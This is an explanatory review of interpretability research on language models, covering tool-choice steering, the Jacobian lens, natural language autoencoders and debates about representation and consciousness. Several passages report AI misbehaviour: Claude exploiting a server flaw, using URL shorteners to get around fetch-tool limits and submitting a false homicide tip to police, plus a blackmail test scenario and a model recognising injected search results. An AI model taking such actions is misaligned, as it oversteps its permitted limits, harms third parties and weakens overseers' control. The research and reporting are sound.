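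The best models' failures were mostly due to the tools' names. The researchers made the change in the last layer, where it can affect only the first token of the name. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get", including get_weather and get_news. Steering a weather request towards get_news produces "get", which the model then completes as get_weather. This rules out all 12 switches among those four tools. Requests for each of the other 11 tools can be switched to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33. That leaves 210 − 12 − 33 = 165 possible switches, and the three best models made 161 to 163 of them.

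The headline result is less informative than it looks, because activations in the last layer mostly concern the next token, and steering there may only raise the score of one word. Wu and colleagues checked this in three models by removing the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names. What remained switched at most 2 of the 210 pairs in the last layer, but it preserved 92% to 100% of the switches in a middle layer. The models therefore seem to make part of the choice before they prepare the tool's name.

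The meaning of the tool vectors is less clear. The vector closest to a new request usually identifies the right tool, but a separate network given only the request does about as well. The vectors might therefore record what the request is about rather than which tool the model will choose. To test this, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice while the request stayed the same. In those cases, the reading from Gemma 3 4B matched the choice made under the current order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B the counts were equal, at 76 each, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 92 and 80, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

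Steering gives better evidence that tool vectors reflect more than topic. It still switched 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B when tested on a set of airline tools that all share one topic. Uexküll's dogs grouped a chair with a sofa because both allowed sitting, and a tool vector may likewise group requests by the action they call for. The shuffling test clearly supports this reading in only one of three models.

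Its practical use is also unproven. With 150 tools instead of 15, the share of calls that switched to the exact target fell to 20–25% in the three models tested. On 20 multi-step airline tasks, the researchers replaced each model's chosen tool with the one its activations indicated. Success rates changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The vectors seemed to predict mistakes, since requests almost equally close to two tools more often led to a wrong call. But each model made only 10 to 19 mistakes, and knowing which lists included tools with example requests predicted them nearly as well.

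### Whether the model calls a tool at all

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers or calls a tool. In two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the decision to call a tool could usually be predicted from activations before the first word of that reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on these activations, using two benchmarks that mix requests a listed tool can handle with requests it cannot. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of calls from non-calls, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their early predictions agreed with those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

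A probe could achieve some of this without detecting a decision. One of the benchmarks, When2Call, includes prompts with no tools, and the absence of a tool schema is enough to predict that the model will not call a tool. So the intervention matters more. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average activation before non-calls from the average before calls, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference.

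| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

These results are from the strongest setting, with 100 examples per figure. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The activations appear to influence whether the model acts. However, the researchers kept applying the change while the model wrote its reasoning and answer, so the experiment does not show that the model's state before it began reasoning determined the decision.

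One example nearly tests whether the model represents what its situation permits. A user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool is `set_volume`. The unmodified model writes that it cannot play music. With the calling direction added, the model still writes that the tool adjusts the volume, but then argues that this must be what the user wants and sets the volume to 100. The change seems to have made the model readier to act without altering its description of the tool, though this is a single case and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the call.

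Wu and colleagues cite three other studies with similar evidence. In two from 2026, Chen and colleagues steer whether or how often a model calls tools. In the third, Healy and colleagues find an internal signal of wrongly selected tools but do not test whether the signal affects the call. There is still little evidence about what a model takes to be possible, as distinct from what it is inclined to do. A better test would keep the request for the song fixed and add or remove a `play_song` tool. Researchers would look for a direction that tracks whether the request is feasible, then change that direction and see whether what the model says it can do and the calls it makes change together.

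### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its fetch tool. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

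In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had assigned it "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about the homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the site contained no description of the perpetrator, and submitted the form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that this happened on July 18 and that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

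The model could not have perceived some of these effects during the test run in July, such as the police department's reaction in October. But Anthropic's account of the causes does not suggest that Claude sent the tip because its consequences lay outside its Umwelt. The company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This describes how Claude responds to an obstacle, and Claude could respond this way even if it registered the obstacle perfectly well.

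The police tip doesn't fit this explanation neatly either, because Claude had no obvious restriction to work around. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic thinks that prompts with clear targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The model had access to the words on the page, including those about the homicide, so if it failed to take account of the form's purpose, the cause was not a missing input channel.

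The URL shorteners suggest that the developers did not fully know the agent's action space. A fetch tool's schema may describe one simple action, retrieving a page. But with an outside service that redirects one address to another, the same tool can reach pages its limits were supposed to exclude. A list of an agent's tools therefore doesn't cover everything the agent can do, just as a description of a hermit crab's claws wouldn't cover everything the crab can do with a borrowed shell.

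Asking Claude would not be enough to find out whether it registered the likely effects of the police tip. After separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said about them. Researchers could instead replay the run in an isolated copy of the website, replacing the police form with one for a fictional detective game and keeping the rest of the page as similar as possible. If Claude submitted both forms equally often and its activations did not distinguish them, it probably had not registered the difference. If its activations did distinguish them, researchers could strengthen that distinction and test whether Claude then stopped before submitting the real form.

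## Reading a model's internal states as words

In the studies of line breaks and tool calls, the researchers had already decided what to look for, such as a character count. An observer may not know what to look for in an unfamiliar task, so several methods start from an activation instead and return words that describe it. Researchers need to check these descriptions by intervention, as they would any label they put on a feature, though the descriptions are easy to mistake for the model's own testimony.

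### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*_U, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, or logit. The logit lens does the same to the vector *h* from an earlier layer:

softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*)),

where norm is the rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. This works well near the end of a model. In earlier layers it often returns meaningless fragments, because the information lies along directions that later layers have yet to convert into ones the unembedding matrix can read.

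The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates that conversion. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they compute

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*_ℓ(*t*)].

Here *h*_ℓ(*t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*_final(*t*′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the change in the *i*th number of the final vector when the *j*th number of the earlier vector rises slightly. E stands for the average over positions *t*, over positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The readout is then

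softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*)).

A made-up model with two numbers per vector shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0), so only the first number counts towards that word. A middle layer stores "spider" in the second number, giving *h* = (0, 3), and later layers usually add the second number to the first. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so *J*_ℓ *h* = (3, 3), and the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3.

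Slopes from a single passage would mix a word's general availability with whatever the model was doing in that passage, and averaging is meant to keep only the general availability. Since *t*′ can be later than *t*, the lens also picks up words that the activation makes more likely later in the text. The drawback is that *J*_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers with one fixed linear map, which may fit a particular text badly.

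### One readout in an open model

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A good continuation is "eight legs", which requires the model to work out that the animal is a spider, a word not in the prompt.

The logit lens returns words such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers examined. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the list shifts towards body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The J-lens therefore shows the hidden step several layers earlier than the logit lens, and in an order that makes sense for the task.

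Another method, the tuned lens, uses a map trained at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the output better than either of the others but tends to skip the hidden steps. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens already returned "red" in the layers where the J-lens still returned "color".

A readout always has a top word, because softmax ranks whatever scores it receives. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the top words are mostly noise, and some lists from later layers also make no sense to the researchers. A readout also doesn't show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with nothing to indicate that the legs belong to the spider.

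### Swapping one word for another

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the token's row of *W*_U *J*_ℓ. To exchange a word *s* for a word *t*, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix *V*, find the activation's coordinates *c* along them, and replace *h* with

*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ swaps the two coordinates. If *c* is (5, 1), the change subtracts 4 units of the first vector and adds 4 of the second.

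In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, it answered "Rugby". This result alone proves little, because the lens finds its vectors by their effect on the model's words, so adding the "Rugby" vector ought to favour "Rugby".

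A harder test is whether other parts of the model's representation of a concept would work as well. The researchers recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into the closest match they could build by adding up 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can build in this way. The number of vectors must be limited because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unlimited number could build almost anything.

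The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation. The researchers swapped each part separately in the naming task.

They ran a similar test on 90 questions with a hidden step, such as one in which the model has to infer "China" before it can answer. This time they represented each hidden concept differently, by averaging activations over several prompts that imply it and subtracting the average for all the hidden concepts. They split this representation using 25 J-lens vectors, and the J-space part typically accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

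| What the swap changed | Naming task: new item among the top five outputs | Hidden-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 59% and 5% figures come from changes that the researchers scaled to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has a length of about √0.065 ≈ 0.25 relative to the whole, and the rest has a length of about 0.97. The naming result therefore shows that the J-space part has far more effect for its size than the rest, but it does not show how the two compare at their natural sizes.

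The zero in the last row is also less informative than it looks. In the naming task, the researchers held fixed the coordinates of the word the model needed to produce, in every layer up to the last, so the model could hardly have produced it by any route. The hidden-step questions avoid this problem because the researchers held fixed the coordinates of the hidden concept rather than the answer. The success rate still fell from 28% to 6%, which is the best evidence that the model reasons with the part of a representation it can put into words.

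One of the hidden-step prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Swapping hidden steps took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained some "8".

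The model can also use the same word to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent it gave. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word had been weak in the readout, perhaps because the model's working representation in those cases did not match any single token.

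### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

The researchers gave Claude passages without naming the language they were in. For a Spanish passage, for example, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model then answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all these tasks, so a word's presence in a readout does not show that the model is using it for the current task.

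The swap applied only to the tokens of the question, so the passage kept its original activations, and the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on those. The experiment therefore shows that naming a language and writing in it depend on different information at the question's tokens, but not that writing never uses the J-space.

A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for the words the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, accuracy on hidden-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was largely unaffected. The model also coped better with school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it did not have to hold the steps internally.

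Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of these findings on an open-weight model, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). *JLence*, a personal project that rebuilt the method on a laptop, tested four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and reproduced five of the six findings it tried. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens ranking six layers before it topped the logit lens ranking, with "France" close behind.

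It could not reproduce the separation between reasoning and automatic processing. Removing 40 J-space directions from Gemma-2-9B lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Automatic abilities fell by 17.4% when the J-space directions were removed and by 42.9% when random ones were. Exchanging Spanish for French also made the model continue the passage in French.

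*JLence* attributes the difference mainly to model size, since Claude is much larger. That is plausible, but the two studies also chose directions differently. Applying the change to the passage as well as the question could also have switched the language of the continuation. Running the original code on a large open-weight model, applying the change first only to the question and then everywhere, would distinguish between these explanations.

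### Three bands of layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues number Claude's layers from 0 to 100 and divide them into three bands, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". In the sensory band, up to about layer 38, the J-lens returns almost nothing readable. In the workspace band, from there to about layer 92, it returns words related to the task, and the same words often stay near the top of its ranking over several neighbouring tokens. In the motor band, which covers the last few layers, the top word is usually the next token.

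An example shows the change from the second band to the third. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers returned "orange", "fruit" and "thinking". The final layers returned "edly", the rest of the word it was copying.

The names suggest a comparison with Uexküll's cycle, in which the first band perceives, the second forms an inner world and the third acts. The last band fits well because its contents closely track the model's next action. The first is less certain, since it is labelled "sensory" largely because the lens detects nothing there, and the lens may work badly so far from the output. But early layers do register properties of the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, computes the character count within its first two layers.

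An experiment that does not use the lens also supports the boundary near layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, the researchers replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. They measured how close the activation at each layer was to the one each country alone would produce. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's. Something like a decision about the word's meaning seems to occur around that layer.

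However, the model still takes in information from earlier in the text well after the "sensory" layers. In another experiment, the researchers added a word's vector to the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They traced this detection partly to a small set of attention heads, mostly in the first half of the middle band, which carry J-space content from one position to another. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

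The middle band also contains preparations for action. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout included "fight", the rhyme the model was planning. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light". Wu and colleagues found that some models choose a tool in their middle layers before they prepare its name.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe a further division within the middle band. Anthropic's team gave Claude passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's vector late in the band made Claude less likely to produce the word in both tasks. Removing it early in the band hardly affected naming the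 concept, but Claude used the word about five times as often when asked to name something else.

The middle band holds both hidden facts about the text and plans for what to write, so it spans Uexküll's division between perception organ and effect organ. The three bands are a useful rough guide to where to look in a model, but only the last corresponds at all closely to a part of Uexküll's cycle.

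### Search results that resembled an attack

In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens returned words suggesting that the model had interpreted its search results as a prompt injection. An auditing program had told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The program then gave it fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models.

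The model's answer left out these allegations and instead reported invented progress in the field. The readout at a position inside the fabricated results included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the readout changed to words such as "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

The readout suggests that the model distinguished these results from ordinary ones, although nothing in its answer revealed this. It is less clear whether the model judged the results by their source or found the claims unbelievable wherever they came from. The researchers also conclude that the recognition led the model to omit the results, but the readout alone does not establish this. A direct test would be to remove the vectors for "fake" and "injection" and check whether the model then repeats the allegations.

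The researchers ran such a test in another scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for about thirty such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing so many vectors could disturb the model in other ways, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing vectors for unrelated words. It still supports the view that the model registered the scenario as artificial and that this affected its behavior.

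### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of an ordinary token's vector and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation *h*. Training reduces the average squared error

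‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

This goal doesn't require readable sentences, and in early trials without preparation, some runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude had written of the texts behind the activations, which brought the fraction to about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that worked, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

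Researchers can check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete, beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually used "mouse" or "house" instead. The method succeeded only about half the time overall, and some endings were odd.

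Since "mouse" was in the edited description, the change might only have made that word more likely. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The description seems to have captured something about the situation that influenced the choice. However, this behaviour was fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public service.

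The method also helped explain a case relevant to the functional cycle. The user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but it was outweighed by a feature for numbers ending in 91, which the model had computed while reading the question. If tool results are the returning effects of a cycle, one would expect later actions to follow an altered result. Here the model registered the altered result but did not base its answer on it, so that prediction is too strong as it stands.

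The main problem with these descriptions is that many of their claims are false. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, an independent test on the Alignment Forum, found that claims from the Opus 4.6 version are right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. These rates are for claims about the text, which people can check in a way that they can't check claims about the model's reasoning.

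The same test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. It used two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, yet 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even for the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward-based training.

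One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text still explained 67% of the variance. False statements may also vary with the text regularly enough for the reconstructor to learn to decode them. Either way, the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description that would mislead a human reader.

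Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found few signs of a hidden code in their descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. They recommend reading for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other means. This seems sensible, and it treats the descriptions more as a source of hypotheses than as a translation. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, at about 500 tokens of text for each activation, whereas the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once researchers have computed *J*_ℓ.

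### What a vocabulary leaves out

The J-lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, most of which are pieces of human writing. A concept that no single token expresses may appear in fragments, as "prompt" and "injection" did, or not at all. An autoencoder can produce whole sentences, but only in human language. Both methods therefore describe models only in words taken from human experience, which the young Uexküll objected to using for animals.

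Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and the concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials, but never when they told the model to think about the concept. The readout shows that the activation favours "damn". It does not show that the model is annoyed at having failed, though a reader will naturally take it that way. The researchers point out that they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear, as the instruction alone might have done so.

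A defender of the J-lens can reply that the verbalizable part of a representation is small but accounts for much of its causal effect. The hidden-step experiments support this for report and reasoning. However, those experiments use tasks in which the model has to produce a particular word, and the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. The character count that Claude uses for line breaks usually stays outside the J-space, although it can enter when Claude is asked for it. That count belongs to the model's Umwelt in the functional sense, whether or not the model can report it. It is a separate question whether the activations outside the J-space also contain distinctions that people have no words for.

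The researchers suggest that words have this special role because producing tokens is the only thing a language model can do. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its J-space. This suggestion resembles Uexküll's view that an animal's possible actions shape how it divides up its world. Comparing models that differ only in what they can produce would test it.

### The debate about a workspace and consciousness

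The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can access. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this idea into an account of particular brain circuits.

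Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim to have found a structure with several functions of access consciousness, and they take no position on phenomenal consciousness. In Uexküll's terms, access consciousness belongs to the functional sense of Umwelt, and phenomenal consciousness belongs to the experiential sense.

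Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine would need both global availability, which lets it use selected information for many purposes, and self-monitoring, which lets it represent its own knowledge and errors. They see clear evidence of the first in Claude and preliminary signs of the second, including the word "damn", and call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. Anthropic invited their commentary, and some of the experiments they discuss came from their exchanges with its researchers.

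They also list differences from the brain, including capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of the 25 describe different aspects of the same thing. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across the whole middle band of layers, and one or two in any single layer. By this measure, the two capacities are closer.

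Ignition is the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the human workspace. The experiment with blended countries found something similar, though the scientists consider the case incomplete. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that circulate through the same regions, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers once for each token. Claude has no body that feels pleasure or pain, and conversations do not change its weights. Dehaene and Naccache think these last two differences would give Claude a very different sense of self from ours, if it has one.

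Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues expect the question of phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be Claude, to dissolve once scientists understand how conscious information is processed. This follows from their theory that being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace. Someone who rejects that theory can accept all the experimental results and still deny that Claude has any experience. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, holds that consciousness requires later stages of processing to feed back to earlier ones, which seems to rule out a standard transformer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the number of successive steps might matter instead, and a transformer's layers can also provide those. Deciding whether they are right requires knowing why feedback matters in brains, which can't be learned from Claude's activations.

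## Whether models draw distinctions that humans lack

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders describe activations in human words, so neither can show whether a model also draws distinctions that people have no words for. Such distinctions are less likely if all capable systems come to represent the world in the same way, because people should then recognise most of what a model distinguishes. But if a system's representation of the world depends on its inputs, actions and training, a model's Umwelt could contain distinctions that no human observer would think to look for.

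### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that the internal representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same world.

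The evidence came from giving networks matched inputs, such as a photograph of a harbour for a vision model and its caption for a language model. The resulting vectors may differ in length and their entries don't correspond, so researchers compare relations among many items instead. A local measure, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, lists the *k* items closest to the harbour in each model and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. If *k* is 10 and the lists share four items, the score is 0.4. A global measure, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities across all the items. Both kinds of score seemed to rise as language models improved.

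*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this rise comes from the size of the networks. Width is one cause, because the chance level of CKA for *n* items and two unrelated sets of *d*-dimensional vectors grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Wider networks therefore look more alike. The chance level of the neighbour measure does not depend on width. It is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for 1,024 items and *k* = 10.

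The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 32-layer networks give 1,024, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher for the deeper pair.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that the harbour photograph might go with a caption about a cat, and compute the score again. After many shuffles, they find the level *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

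*s*_cal = max((*s* − *τ*)/(*s*_max − *τ*), 0),

where *s* is the original score and *s*_max is the highest possible one, usually 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a *τ* of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14. When the reported figure is the best match over all layers, they repeat the whole search after each shuffle, so that *τ* includes the luck of the search.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's ability.

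| Measure | Type | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Local | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global convergence largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 still gives some support, but much less than the original figures seemed to give. The local agreement remains, but only about which items are neighbours, and the models do not increasingly agree on how far apart those neighbours are.

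Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge towards shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because systems that agree on the whole pattern must also agree on neighbourhoods, but not vice versa. For example, two models might both place the harbour beside a marina and a pier, yet disagree about whether it is more like an airport or a lake.

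Knowing that models agree on neighbours also doesn't tell us what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the Platonic hypothesis with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a detector responds to horses and also to cows at dusk. It might represent "horse" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and make none. A second detector with the same responses would get a perfect similarity score, but we still wouldn't know which of these the detectors represent. The paper suggests that analysing the tasks a system performs could help, which is close to Uexküll's practice of asking what an animal does with a stimulus.

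### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, that systems have similar representations where their ecological constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, sense organs, effectors, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and training objective.

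On this account, each system reaches a compromise that suits its own constraints, and no single representation is best for all of them. Sharp vision helps some hunters, for example, but Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain would have to be about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as finely as its centre. An animal that mainly needs to notice a predator rushing towards it may do better with a quick, blurry image.

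On the universal view, there is one best representation, and departures from it are errors or noise. Researchers call this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. On the Umwelt view, Bosch and colleagues predict partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations and the differences follow from each system's constraints. Echolocation and sight carry very different information, but both can reveal a solid obstacle, so a bat and a person may well both represent obstacles.

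Bosch and colleagues attribute the close resemblance between current models and people to a "human-centric Umwelt" that the models all share. Vision models learn from photographs that people took in places where people live. Many learn to sort these photographs into categories that people have named, and their architectures borrow from ideas about human vision. Studies of alignment between models and people have therefore compared systems shaped by a narrow range of the possible constraints, and agreement among those systems is weak evidence about systems outside that range.

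Their wording is slightly circular. They write that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, but an Umwelt in the functional sense already consists partly of what the system can detect. The testable claim is that the constraints determine the representations.

The evidence is a review of known differences. Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a star compass, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. In people, learning to read produces a specialised brain area, and years of playing Pokémon in childhood can too. Standard vision networks rely more on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. Networks also rarely predict brain activity as well as the consistency between people's brain responses would allow.

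This shows convincingly that many differences are systematic. It is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns systems with ample capacity and data. A moth has little of either, and reliance on texture could be a systematic error that disappears in better networks. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that more capacity and data might remove the differences, but they expect other constraints to preserve them. They argue, for example, that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations. They also concede that an enormous model might combine all Umwelten, though it would then need a way to select the part relevant to each situation.

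A model can learn human concepts without human data, which supports the view that such concepts are universal. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded humanlike play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its network.

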